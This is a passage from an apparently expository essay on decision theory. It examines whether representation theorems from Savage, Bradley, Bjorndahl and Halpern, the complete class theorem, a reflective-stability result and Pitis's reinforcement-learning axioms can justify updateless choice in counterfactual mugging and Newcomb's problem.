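It then matters what "if" means. In elementary logic, "if tails, I pay" is true whenever the coin doesn't land tails or the agent pays. On this reading, called the material conditional, the paying policy amounts to "heads, or tails and I pay", and the refusing policy to "heads, or tails and I refuse". If the coin lands heads, both are true, so neither separates agents who would have paid from agents who would not. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be either sort. Heads is then worth $5,000 to her on average, and Jeffrey's formula gives

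paying: (1/2 · 5,000 − 1/4 · 100) / (3/4) = $3,300

refusing: (1/2 · 5,000 + 1/4 · 0) / (3/4) ≈ $3,333

The prize raises the value of both policies equally, and refusing wins because it saves the $100.

The material conditional also causes trouble when there is no predictor. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, cite a proof by Rothfus that an agent who reads policies as material conditionals and maximises desirability can be dynamically inconsistent. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. After heads an agent can have A, worth 0, or C, worth 1, and after tails she can have B, worth 10, or D, worth 11. She expects to take A only 10% of the time after heads, and B 90% of the time after tails. The policy of taking A on heads and B on tails is then the proposition "A or B". A has probability 0.05 and B has probability 0.45, so if the proposition is true, the chance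 of A is 0.1 and the chance of B is 0.9. The policy is therefore worth 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9. By the same calculation, the policy of taking C on heads and D on tails is worth only 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 11 = 2. She ranks "A or B" higher because its truth would be good evidence of tails, even though it gives her less however the coin lands. Once she sees the coin, she prefers C to A if it landed heads and D to B if it landed tails, so she no longer wants to follow the policy she ranked higher.

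A better reading would make the probability of "if X, then Y" equal to the conditional probability of Y given X. This is Adams' Thesis, named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, and it fits the way people talk. If someone rolls a fair die, "if it lands even, it lands six" seems to have probability 1/3. But David Lewis showed that the thesis conflicts with the ordinary laws of probability. Under the thesis, the conditional has probability 1 given that the die lands six and probability 0 given that it doesn't. Its overall probability must then be 1 · 1/6 + 0 · 5/6 = 1/6, which is the probability of a six, not 1/3. The same argument works for nearly any X and Y, so the thesis would make nearly every such pair probabilistically independent.

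### Bradley's conditionals

Many philosophers concluded that Adams' Thesis was false. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, keeps it and gives up the assumption that conditionals obey the same logic as other propositions. Factual propositions still have ordinary probabilities. Conditionals belong to a larger structure with its own rules. For example, "if a, then if b, c" means the same as "if a and b, c". Savage's acts fit into this structure as conjunctions of conditionals, of the form "if the state is X, I get this, and if it is not X, I get that".

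Bradley proves a representation theorem for preferences over factual and conditional prospects together. If they obey the axioms, there is exactly one probability function P and one desirability function V, up to a choice of scale, that represent them. Factual propositions follow Jeffrey's formula. For a policy whose conditions f₁, f₂ and so on are mutually exclusive and cover every case,

V(if f₁, g₁; if f₂, g₂; …) = Σ P(fᵢ) · V(fᵢ & gᵢ)

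This is Savage's formula, except that the value of a consequence can depend on the state it occurs in. Savage's and Jeffrey's theories thus become parts of one theory, which explicitly includes policies among the things the agent ranks.

Two of Bradley's axioms limit how she may rank it:

- Independence: if two policies agree about what happens in every case but one, the agent's preference between them depends only on the conditional for that case.
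- Preference for conditionals: the agent prefers "if f, A" to "if f, B" exactly when she prefers "f and A" to "f and B".

In counterfactual mugging, the two policies have the same conditional for heads, "I take whatever Omega gives me". An agent who prefers the paying policy must, by independence, prefer "if tails, I pay" to "if tails, I refuse". By the other axiom, she must then prefer "tails and I pay" to "tails and I refuse". But paying on tails loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so if she cares only about money, she cannot obey both axioms and still prefer the paying policy. If she again thinks heads is worth $5,000 on average, the formula gives 1/2 · 5,000 − 1/2 · 100 = $2,450 for paying and $2,500 for refusing.

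So the LessWrong comment's claim about Joyce's axioms is only half true of Bradley's, which limit how the agent may rank policies but not which policies may be available.

We can avoid this result by writing the prize into the policies. The paying policy becomes "if heads, I receive $10,000, and if tails, I pay", and the refusing policy becomes "if heads, I receive nothing, and if tails, I refuse". They now differ in both conditionals, so independence doesn't apply, and the formula gives $4,950 and $0. As with Savage, though, we have to know in advance how Omega would respond to each policy. The agent chooses whether to pay on tails, and what she would receive on heads is a consequence of that choice.

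### Will the best policy still look best later?

Huttegger and Rothfus ask which kind of conditional would guarantee that a policy judged best at the start still looks best as the agent carries it out. They borrow two properties from a later book by Bradley and use the term "Bradley indicative" for any conditional that has both. The first, the Indicative Property, is in effect the axiom of preference for conditionals. The second, Additivity, requires a policy's value to be the sum of the values of its conditionals.

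They prove that if policies are made of Bradley indicatives, an agent who maximises desirability is dynamically consistent in every decision tree, provided she revises her beliefs and desires by conditioning on what she learns. Her own choices cannot upset the ranking, because the value of a policy already takes them into account. Only new information could do so, and for that case the proof has four steps:

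1. By Additivity, the value of the best policy is a sum with one term for each thing she might learn.
2. Each term must be as large as possible. Otherwise she could replace that conditional with a better one, leave the rest alone, and get a better policy.
3. By the Indicative Property, if "if E, I do X" is the best conditional for E, then "E and I do X" is the best conjunction.
4. When she learns E, the value of doing X becomes V(E & X) − V(E). The same amount comes off every alternative, so X is still best.

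Neither property is enough on its own. A partial converse also holds. If an agent ranks "if a, b" at least as high as "if a, c" but prefers "a and c" to "a and b", there is a decision tree in which she ranks one policy at least as high as another at the start but ranks it lower later.

The proof doesn't apply to the agent who pays Omega, because of step 2. If we write the prize into the paying policy, replacing "if tails, I pay" with "if tails, I refuse" gives a policy that would be worth $5,000, more than any other, but Omega's rule makes it impossible. If we leave the prize out, the replacement is possible but Additivity becomes implausible. Huttegger and Rothfus defend Additivity by arguing that each conditional concerns only the case where its own condition is true, and so doesn't influence the others. That is reasonable for a company planning how much to produce at different levels of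 demand, but in counterfactual mugging, what the agent would do on tails determines what she gets on heads.

They also use an example to explain why policies should use indicative conditionals, which concern what is true if something is in fact the case, rather than subjunctive ones, which concern what would be true if it were. Someone with very low self-esteem is sure that a prestigious law firm will not offer her a job. If the firm were to make an offer, accepting would be good. But if she learns that it has in fact made one, she will conclude that the job is worse than she thought, and she should decline. A policy has to specify what she should do when she actually has the offer, so it should use the indicative. They add that strictly counterfactual worlds don't matter to someone making a plan.

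This is convincing for ordinary planning, but Omega pays the agent on heads for what she would have done on tails, which gives her a reason to care about a counterfactual world. Huttegger and Rothfus partly allow for such cases. They accept that causal theorists may be right to judge a policy by supposing, subjunctively, that the agent carries it out. They also note that a strategy in game theory specifies a move even at points the player's earlier moves have ruled out, and that subjunctive conditionals may matter there.

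### Sequences of conditional actions

Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, avoid the logic of conditionals by treating policies as small programs. The basic actions are doing nothing and making some statement true. The agent can repeatedly combine actions using "if this holds, do A, otherwise do B" and "do A, then do B". For example, a policy could be to ring a doorbell, then ring it again if nobody answers.

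Making a statement true doesn't determine everything else that happens. For example, if a government raises the minimum wage to $15, businesses may or may not replace workers with machines. The agent must have some view of which result would follow, and the theorem represents that view with a selection function, which picks one resulting state for each starting state and statement. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if an agent's preferences over these programs are complete and transitive and satisfy a further axiom called cancellation, then there is a set of states, a probability function, a utility function and a selection function that represent her as maximising expected utility.

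Cancellation applies to two lists of programs that contain the same steps for each starting state, counting repetitions. If every program in the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the last program in the second list must be at least as good as the last in the first. Suppose the agent could hand over $100 on heads as well as on tails. For each coin outcome, "pay on tails only" and "pay on heads only" together contain the same steps as "never pay" and "always pay". So if she finds "pay on tails only" at least as good as "never pay", she must find "always pay" at least as good as "pay on heads only".

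The table gives the expected value of each of the four policies under Omega's usual rule and under an alternative rule. Under the alternative, Omega gives $10,000 to any agent that would do the same thing on heads as on tails, regardless of how the coin lands.

| Policy | Usual rule | Reward for doing the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails only | $4,950 | −$50 |
| Never pay | $0 | $10,000 |
| Always pay | $4,900 | $9,900 |
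| Pay on heads only | −$50 | −$50 |

Under the usual rule, an agent who ranks the policies by these values satisfies cancellation, so the theorem applies to her. The representation assigns a number to each starting state together with the steps taken from it, then adds these numbers up. "Pay on tails only" and "never pay" differ only on tails, so the first policy's whole advantage of $4,950 has to come from tails. But with a fair coin, this means she appears, oddly, to regard handing over $100 as a gain of $9,900. The representation fits all her preferences among the four policies but leaves out her reason for them, which is the prize on heads.

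Under the other rule, she violates the axiom. She prefers "never pay" to "pay on tails only", so cancellation requires her to find "pay on heads only" at least as good as "always pay", even though "always pay" is worth $9,950 more. Her preferences are sensible, but the theorem does not cover them. Bjorndahl and Halpern concede that cancellation "is not particularly intuitive", and that it is reasonable only if the steps taken from each starting state include everything about a program that matters to the decision. That condition fails when someone rewards the agent for her policy as a whole.

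Selection functions cause a separate difficulty for sequences of actions, even if the agent observes nothing along the way. In the theory of counterfactuals developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a selection function takes a starting world and a statement, and picks the closest possible world to that starting world where the statement is true. Suppose a government is considering a higher minimum wage together with a tax cut for employers. The closest world with both might be one where firms keep their staff. But the closest world with the higher wage alone might be one where firms automate, and the closest world to that one with the tax cut added might still be automated. The government can therefore judge the package worthwhile at the start, but no longer judge the tax cut worthwhile after the wage has gone up.

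For this reason, Halpern and Piermont (2024) write in *Subjective Causality*, a preprint of their paper on interventions, that "we lose some dynamic consistency in Lewis-style models". In their own causal models, setting two variables one after the other, in either order, gives the same result as setting both together. The problem therefore does not arise for simple interventions, though it may for conditional ones. They say they expect this and plan to investigate it, but they do not present it as a theorem. The published version keeps the point about order but drops the mention of dynamic consistency.

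### Far more prospects than policies

Counterfactual mugging offers only two policies, and choosing between them reveals little about an agent. If she values money linearly, paying is the better policy whenever her prior probability of heads is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. Someone who sees her pay cannot tell whether she thought heads had a 2% chance or a 98% chance. Theorists get a definite probability function out of preferences by assuming that the agent ranks a great many other things as well:

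- Von Neumann and Morgenstern need a ranking of every lottery over the prizes. (They use it to find the utilities, since the probabilities are given.)
- Savage needs a ranking of every function from states to outcomes. With two states and the three prizes +$10,000, $0 and −$100, there are nine functions, of which two are policies the agent can adopt. His sixth axiom also requires states that she can divide ever more finely, so the real number is infinite.
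- Bjorndahl and Halpern need preferences over programs of unlimited length, although their theorem doesn't make the probabilities unique.
- Bradley assumes that for any two factual propositions, some further condition would make the first exactly as good as the second. He also assumes that for any two prospects there is another whose desirability is the sum of theirs.

If anything is better than neutral, Bradley's last assumption implies that there are prospects twice as good, four times as good, and so on without limit. Joyce thinks a rational agent should not have such unbounded preferences. Bradley replies that the assumption could be restricted to prospects within certain bounds, though this would make the mathematics harder. He regards the condition about equally good propositions as a technical aid that doesn't distort the result.

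When the outcomes are sums of money, the extra prospects are no stranger for policies than for single actions. One of Savage's nine functions gives $10,000 on heads and $0 on tails. Omega will not offer that to anyone, but a bookmaker could, and the agent can easily rank it above the paying policy. The extra prospects become a problem if she cares about the policy itself. Suppose the outcome on heads is "I receive $10,000 as someone who would have paid". Savage's theory then requires her to rank a function that assigns this outcome to heads and "I refuse to pay" to tails, even though someone who refuses to pay on tails cannot be someone who would have paid.

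Joyce's theorem starts from propositions rather than functions, so the agent does not have to rank impossible combinations as if they were options. She still has to compare any two propositions under any supposition, which is far more than choosing a policy involves. Armendt's suggestion for actions would help here too, because the agent's ranking of the policies she could adopt would only have to be extendible to a complete ranking that obeys the axioms. A ranking of two policies is easy to extend in this way, but there are usually many possible extensions, with many different priors. An updateless agent keeps acting on her prior whatever she observes, so her later choices may depend on which of these priors she has. Joyce's theorem gets the prior from a separate ranking of how confident she is in each proposition, and her choices among policies need not reveal it.

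## Which theorems are about policies from the start?

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Joyce are about lotteries, acts and propositions respectively, so a policy had to be turned into one of these before they applied to it. Three other theorems apply to policies directly. The complete class theorem, from statistics, compares rules for responding to data. A theorem posted online in April 2026 concerns a leader who chooses a successor to act in her place. A 2019 theorem from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, ranks policies together with the situations in which they start. All three connect sensible choices among policies with maximising expected utility. But they assume that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to the policy behind them, which rules out the predictors in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual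 mugging.

### The complete class theorem

*Statistical Inference Lecture Four* (Shaw, 2019) credits this theorem to the statistician Abraham Wald. The university notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* illustrate its setting with two urns. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. A statistician sees the colour of one ball and has to say which urn it came from. The loss from a wrong answer is 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2.

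A decision rule gives an answer for each colour, so it is a policy. It may also leave the answer to chance. The risk of a rule d is its expected loss when θ is the true state of the world:

R(θ, d) = Σₓ Σₐ P(x | θ) · d(a | x) · L(θ, a)

Here P(x | θ) is the chance of observing x, d(a | x) is the chance that the rule then selects action a, and L(θ, a) is the resulting loss. For example, a rule that answers "urn 1" only for green balls is wrong 30% of the time if the urn is urn 1, which gives a risk of 3. It is wrong 20% of the time if the urn is urn 2, which gives a risk of 1.2. There are eight rules that don't use chance:

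| Colours for which the rule answers "urn 1" | Risk if it is urn 1 | Risk if it is urn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 |
| Blue | 8 | 2.4 |
| Red | 9 | 2.4 |
| Red and blue | 7 | 4.8 |
| Red and green | 2 | 3.6 |
| Blue and green | 1 | 3.6 |
| All | 0 | 6 |

One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. For instance, "blue and green" dominates "red and green". A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Four of the eight rules are admissible: "none", "green", "blue and green" and "all".

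So far the statistician has needed no opinion about which urn is more likely. If she has a prior, she can use it to average each rule's risks over the two urns, and a rule with the lowest average is Bayes-optimal for that prior. When the urns are equally likely, "green" is best, with an average risk of 2.1. As the prior probability of urn 1 rises from 0 to 1, the best rule changes from "none" to "green" at about 0.15, then to "blue and green" at about 0.55 and to "all" at about 0.71. These are the four admissible rules, and no prior makes any of the other four best. The complete class theorem generalises this to finite problems, where a rule is admissible only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

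The theorem depends on allowing rules that use chance. The online post *Complete Class* gives an example with two possible worlds, no observations and three actions. This time the numbers are payoffs, so higher is better. The actions pay (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), with the payoff in the first world listed first. None of the three dominates another. If q is the probability of the first world, their expected payoffs are 2, 10 − 9q and 1 + 9q. The last two always add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more, and no prior makes (2, 2) the best choice. If rules could not use chance, (2, 2) would still be admissible and the theorem would fail. When they can, (2, 2) is inadmissible, because an agent who tosses a fair coin between the other two actions expects (5.5, 5.5), which is better in both worlds.

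The proof uses the same idea:

1. Represent each rule by a point whose coordinates are its expected payoffs in each world. An agent can use chance to choose between any two rules, and the expected payoffs of the mixture are averages of theirs. So every point on the straight line between two attainable points is also attainable, which means that the attainable set is convex.
2. Take an admissible rule with point r. The points that would be improvements on r, because they are at least as high in every coordinate and higher in one, form a second convex set. The two sets don't overlap, since otherwise some rule would dominate this one.
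3. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a flat boundary through r with the attainable points on or below it and the improvements on or above it. With two worlds the boundary is a line, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = constant.
4. None of the weights w can be negative, because raising any coordinate of r gives an improvement. Scaled to add up to one, they form a prior, and no attainable point has a higher weighted average than r.

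In the example, the boundary is the line through (1, 10) and (10, 1), which gives each world a weight of 1/2.

The converse holds if the prior gives every world a positive probability. A rule that is Bayes-optimal for such a prior is admissible, because any rule that dominated it would have a higher average payoff. The converse can fail if the prior gives some world zero probability. If that is the second of two worlds, payoffs of (10, 1) and (10, 0) have the same average, although the first dominates the second.

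*Complete Class* stated that every admissible rule is optimal for some prior that gives every state positive probability, until a reader found a counterexample. Suppose an agent has to state the probability that a coin will land heads, and is penalized by the square of her error. Always stating 0 is admissible, because every other answer does worse if the coin lands tails, but it is optimal only if she is certain of tails. The counterexample works only because there are infinitely many possible answers. If the states, observations and actions are all finite in number, the attainable set has flat sides and corners, so every admissible rule is optimal for some prior that gives every state positive probability.

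The post presents this argument as better than the better-known ones in which a bookmaker exploits an inconsistent agent, since those rely on bets that the agent may never be offered. Here the agent who picks (2, 2) has another option with a higher payoff in either world. The theorem also needs no axioms about how she ranks policies in general, but it takes the numerical payoffs and the mixing probabilities as given. The post suggests getting the payoffs by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each world.

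The weights also don't have to be anyone's beliefs. A statistician who answers "urn 1" only for green balls could have any prior between about 0.15 and 0.55, or none at all. The proof doesn't require the coordinates to be possible worlds either. If they are the utilities of different people, then by the same argument an undominated collective decision maximises some weighted sum of those utilities, which is close to a result by the economist John Harsanyi.

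In the formula for risk, the loss L(θ, a) depends only on the state and the action, and the probability P(x | θ) depends only on the state. The rule d therefore affects the risk only through the actions it selects.

### A leader who picks a successor

The post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (April 2026) starts from behaviour instead of payoffs or preferences. An agent faces a scenario, an ordered list of lotteries, one for each available action. She responds with an action or a probability for each action. The first of the two axioms, consequentialism, requires that her response depend only on the list. This is a weak requirement on its own. An agent who always takes the first action satisfies it, and so does one who picks the lottery with expected value closest to 12.

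The second axiom is reflective stability. For example, the leader of an organisation is about to retire and has to choose a successor. The successor will face one of several scenarios, and the leader knows only their probabilities. The leader cares only about how each candidate would respond in each scenario, so choosing a candidate amounts to choosing a policy. Each candidate also gives the leader a lottery over final outcomes, which is the average of what the candidate would bring about in each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The leader is therefore choosing among lotteries, and this choice is itself a scenario.

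A candidate is valid if, in every scenario, he would bring about the same lottery as the leader would. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever a valid candidate exists, her choice leads to the same overall lottery as picking one would. The theorem is that a consequentialist is reflectively stable if and only if she maximises expected utility, in a sense that includes a rule for breaking ties.

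A direction is a way of shifting probability between outcomes. It is free in a scenario if the leader could have moved in that direction from her chosen lottery. The proof begins with the lemma that, for a stable leader, if a direction is free in one scenario, the opposite direction is not free in any other.

Consider the agent who aims for 12, and suppose the only outcomes are $0 and $20. Each lottery is then fully described by its expected value. Offered $12 or $16, she takes $12, so she could have moved up. Offered $12 or $8, she again takes $12, so she could have moved down. Now compare two successions, each with two equally likely scenarios:

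| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First succession: choice of $12 or $16 | $12 | $12 |
| First succession: choice of $12 or $8 | $12 | $8 |
| Overall value in the first succession | $12 | $10 |
| Second succession: choice of $12 or $16 | $16 | $12 |
| Second succession: both actions give $8 | $8 | $8 |
| Overall value in the second succession | $12 | $10 |

In the first succession, candidate 1 would act as the leader would, and in the second, candidate 2 would. She sees the same list both times, $12 and then $10, so the first axiom requires the same response. She takes $12 both times, so in the second succession her successor behaves differently from her. The same construction works against any leader who leaves opposite directions free.

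The next step is to collect all the directions that the leader leaves free in any scenario. Further lemmas show that this set is convex and that exactly one hyperplane separates it from the set of opposite directions. The direction perpendicular to that hyperplane assigns a number to every outcome. This assignment is the leader's utility function, and she always chooses a lottery that maximizes its expected value.

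Some lotteries will still tie. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets an agent settle ties however she likes, but here arbitrary choices would again leave opposite directions free. The proof therefore repeats the argument among the tied lotteries to obtain a second utility function, then a third, until no ties are left. An agent with four possible outcomes needs up to three functions. She compares lotteries lexicographically, by the first function, then by the second if they tie, and so on. Someone who values Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has to break all ties of this kind in the same direction.

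The other half of the theorem, that expected utility maximisers are reflectively stable, is simpler to prove. In each scenario, a valid candidate obtains as much expected utility as any candidate could. Since every candidate faces the same probabilities of scenarios, no candidate can do better overall. The tie-breaking functions work the same way.

This step requires the probabilities to be the same for every candidate, and the definition of a succession makes them "independent of the chosen successor". The post's goal is to apply something like the theorem to thinking, treating the choice of a thought as the choice of one's next self. But according to the post, the assumption may not suit that use, because thinking can improve an agent's predictions.

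### Preferences over states and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states and receives a reward at each step. When it takes action a in state s, a transition function T(s, a) gives the probability of each next state. The usual aim is to maximise the sum of rewards, with each reward multiplied by a fixed discount factor γ < 1 for every step of delay. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether rational preferences have to take this form.

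Pitis ranks pairs (s, Π), in which the agent starts in state s and follows policy Π from then on. Ranking policies alone would not work, because one policy may be better than another in some states and worse in others. Ranking completed sequences of events would not work either, because it is unclear how to judge a sequence in which the agent took a serious risk but came to no harm.

There are seven axioms. The first four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applied to lotteries over these pairs. The other three are:

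- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: the agent is indifferent between two policies that would produce exactly the same behaviour and results from its current state.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers "do a, then follow Π" to "do a, then follow Ω" exactly when, having done a but not yet seen the next state, it prefers Π to Ω.
- Horizon continuity: the value of following Π for n steps and then switching to Ω approaches the value of following Π forever as n grows.

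This form of dynamic consistency applies before and after the agent acts, but not before and after it learns which state resulted. Pitis also assumes that preferences over the pairs don't depend on the time or on how the agent reached its state.

From these axioms Pitis derives a recursive equation. If aΠ means doing a first and then following Π, and s′ is the next state, then

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

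The proof fixes s and a and compares two ways of ranking the policies Π that could follow. One uses U(s, aΠ), the value before the agent acts, and the other uses E[U(s′, Π)], the expected value afterwards. Dynamic consistency implies that both give the same ranking. Both functions are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so the first must be a positive multiple of the second plus a constant. The multiplier is the discount factor Γ(s, a), and the constant is the reward R(s, a).

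The discount factor can therefore vary with the state and the action, and some reasonable preferences require it to. In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can step down one path at a time but can't climb back up. It values staying on the high path at 50, on the middle path at 0 and on the low path at 100. Going down to the low path without delay is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, and waiting one step first lowers either value by 10.

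Under a fixed γ, a step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path a reward of 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path forever gets a higher value than staying on the high path, although the agent values them at 0 and 50. With γ = 0.9, for example, the middle path gets −20 and the high path −30. Letting the discount factor differ between the paths solves the problem. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, staying there is worth 25 + 0.5 · 50 = 50, and going down after one step is worth 25 + 0.5 · 70 = 60. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 also give the right values.

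The factor can even exceed 1, as long as the distant future still fades in importance. Suppose the agent slips from the high path to the middle one half the time, and the factor on the high path is 1.2. If it goes down to the low path after slipping, its policy has the value U = 25 + 1.2 · (0.5U + 0.5 · 80), which gives U = 182.5. The total would be infinite if the agent never slipped, but the probability of that is zero. Pitis also proves that for every problem of this kind, there is an ordinary problem with a fixed γ that has the same best policy with the same value. But the ordinary problem may rank the other policies in the wrong order, as it does on the cliff.

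Later work developed this approach. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) derives a reward and a multiplier on future utility from preferences over sequences of states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over histories of observations and actions. It adds an axiom requiring that putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1.

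In Pitis's theorem, the next state depends on the current state s and the action a, but not on the policy Π. Bowling and colleagues likewise compare policies by the histories they produce in an environment that "typically is fixed throughout". Two policies that take the same action now must therefore give each possible next state the same probability, even if they would act differently later.

### Newcomb's problem in the three theorems

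In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates if the state is the contents of the opaque box, so the complete class theorem implies that no prior makes taking one box the best choice. But defining the state this way leaves out the connection between the policy and the contents.

If we let the payoffs depend on the policy instead, the proof can fail at its first step, because the attainable set may not be convex. Suppose a perfect predictor fills the box only for agents who are certain to take one box, so it leaves the box empty for anyone who will decide by tossing a coin. The policy of taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and the policy of taking both is worth $1,000. Tossing a fair coin between them should be worth the average, $500,500, but it is worth only $500 because the box will be empty.

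The theorem's conclusion can then be false as well. In the earlier example, the actions pay (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). If a predictor makes sure that any policy involving chance pays nothing in either world, no available policy dominates (2, 2). It is therefore admissible, but no prior makes it best.

In the theorem about successors, suppose the predictor examines the successor before preparing the boxes, and the leader wants as much money as possible. She would take both boxes whether she faced a full box or an empty one, so the valid candidate is the one who takes both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, choosing him yields $11,000 on average, while choosing a candidate who takes one box yields $990,000. The valid candidate gets less on average, even though he does better in each scenario, because he is much more likely to face the empty box. If the leader maximises expected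 money, she picks the second candidate, so she is not reflectively stable. If she picks the valid one, she gives up $979,000 on average.

We can test Pitis's theorem by adding an earlier step in which the agent walks into the room while the predictor prepares the boxes. If transitions are fixed, walking in leads to a full box with the same probability whatever the agent does next. Once inside, the agent values taking both boxes $1,000 more than taking one, so dynamic consistency requires it to prefer the policy of taking both before it walks in. But if the predictor responds to the policy, the probability of a full box is 99% under the policy of taking one box and 1% under the policy of taking both. There is then no single distribution T(s, a) under which to compare the agent's possible next choices, so the axiom no longer has a definite meaning.

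Counterfactual mugging poses the same problem here as it did for Savage's acts. If payoffs depend only on the coin and the action taken, the policy of refusing to pay dominates the policy of paying.

The assumption matters for learning programs too. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study agents that estimate the value of each action and favour the highest. They prove that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions still look best once the agent is following it. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable, because an agent that is sure to take one box can expect the million to be there, and taking both would then bring it another $1,000.

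### Is the assumption harmless?

The theorems assume that an agent's policy influences the world only through its actions, which is usually true. The contents of an urn don't depend on the statistician's rule, and the weather doesn't depend on anyone's policy about umbrellas. Many apparent exceptions also fit the theorems once we describe the state more fully. If drivers give way to a car because it has braked in the past, they are responding to its earlier actions, and we can include its resulting reputation in the state. The assumption fails only when the policy has some other influence, as when a predictor inspects the agent's program.

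Even that case can be brought in by changing what counts as a state. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) deals with actions that affect the event an agent is betting on by treating each action as leading to a separate environment. We can do the same for policies and let each state specify how the predictor would respond to every policy. In Newcomb's problem there are four such states, if we consider only policies that don't use chance:

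| How the predictor would respond | Policy of taking one box | Policy of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the box only for an agent that takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Fill the box in either case | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Leave the box empty in either case | $0 | $1,000 |
| Fill the box only for an agent that takes both | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Neither policy dominates the other now, and each is best for some prior. An agent who rules out the last row should take one box if she thinks the first row is more than 0.1% likely. She can make the attainable set convex again by drawing lots between policies before the predictor looks, so that the predictor sees only the policy she has drawn. Drawing lots in advance can matter a great deal when there is a predictor, but it makes no difference in an ordinary problem, because *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* proves that any rule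 that uses chance is equivalent to a lottery over rules that don't. If she can draw lots in advance, the proof of the complete class theorem works without further changes.

This is the best defence of the assumption, and it saves the mathematics of that theorem. But it doesn't settle which policy is rational, because we still have to decide which rows belong in the table. A causal theorist who is already standing in front of the boxes will accept only two states, "full" and "empty", and an evidential theorist has no reason to agree. The same disagreement arose for Easwaran's principle of dominance, and the idea of an admissible policy doesn't resolve it. We can fill in the four rows only if we have already accepted a view about what would happen if the agent had a different policy.

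Using the theorems in their original form to defend updateless choice would also beg the question, because they assume that the world doesn't respond to the policy, which excludes the disputed cases. Under that assumption, the best policy in problems like the urn consists of the best action for each observation, so the two approaches lead to the same choices.

The first axiom of the theorem about successors also excludes the updateless agent. After tails in counterfactual mugging, the available outcomes are −$100 and $0, the same as for someone who is simply asked to throw away $100. An updateless agent pays in the first case and refuses in the second, but a consequentialist has to choose the same way in both. The axiom is a form of separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The economist Peter Hammond used a related principle in an earlier argument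 for expected utility. Separability may be a good principle, but anyone who thinks the agent should pay Omega has already rejected it.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, argue that policy-dependent environments are common enough to need a different approach. Their examples include human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car will drive, and users who adapt to the known behaviour of a recommendation system. Their agent considers a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected value under any hypothesis is highest. When an observation rules out part of what could have happened, the agent keeps the expected value of that part in its calculation so its later evaluations stay consistent with its earlier ones. In their tests on Newcomb's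 problem, it chose the strategy with the highest reward. The agent can choose policies in a world that responds to them, but in general it maximises worst-case expected value instead of expected utility under a single prior.

In the discussion below *Complete Class*, its author suggests that dominance arguments may not apply when an agent has some control over the facts she is uncertain about. One reader proposes giving up probabilities and having the agent rank combinations of outcomes, one for each possible world. In counterfactual mugging, she would compare "+$10,000 on heads and −$100 on tails" directly with "$0 on heads and $0 on tails". She can then prefer to pay without violating any principle about separate worlds. But, as with Savage's acts, she first has to know how Omega would respond to each policy.

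## When do the best policy and the best actions coincide?

In the urn problem, the statistician's best policy consists of the best answer for each colour of ball. Ex ante and ex post evaluation agree in this way whenever a problem meets three conditions:

- The policy does not affect how likely each observation is.
- The payoff depends only on the state of the world and the action the agent actually takes, not on what she would have done after a different observation.
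- The agent remembers what she knew and did earlier.

### Why the two usually agree

Let o stand for an observation, s for a state of the world and π(o) for the action that policy π assigns to o. Under the three conditions, the policy's expected utility is

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o) · Σₛ P(s | o) · u(s, π(o))

As in the umbrella case, each term depends only on the response to one observation, so we can maximize the total by maximizing each term separately. Since P(o) is the same for every policy, the best response to o is the action a with the highest value of Σ P(s | o) · u(s, a). An updateful agent maximizes this same sum after she observes o.

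Suppose a gardener can cover her plants for $20, and will lose $100 if she leaves them uncovered and there is a frost. She hears a frost warning on 40% of evenings. Frost follows 75% of the warnings and 10% of the evenings without one. She has four policies:

| Policy | Value after a warning | Value after no warning | Expected value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cover | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 |
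| Cover only after a warning | −$20 | −$10 | −$14 |
| Cover only if there is no warning | −$75 | −$20 | −$42 |
| Never cover | −$75 | −$10 | −$36 |

The best policy is to cover the plants only after a warning. It combines the better action after a warning (−$20 instead of −$75) with the better action after no warning (−$10 instead of −$20).

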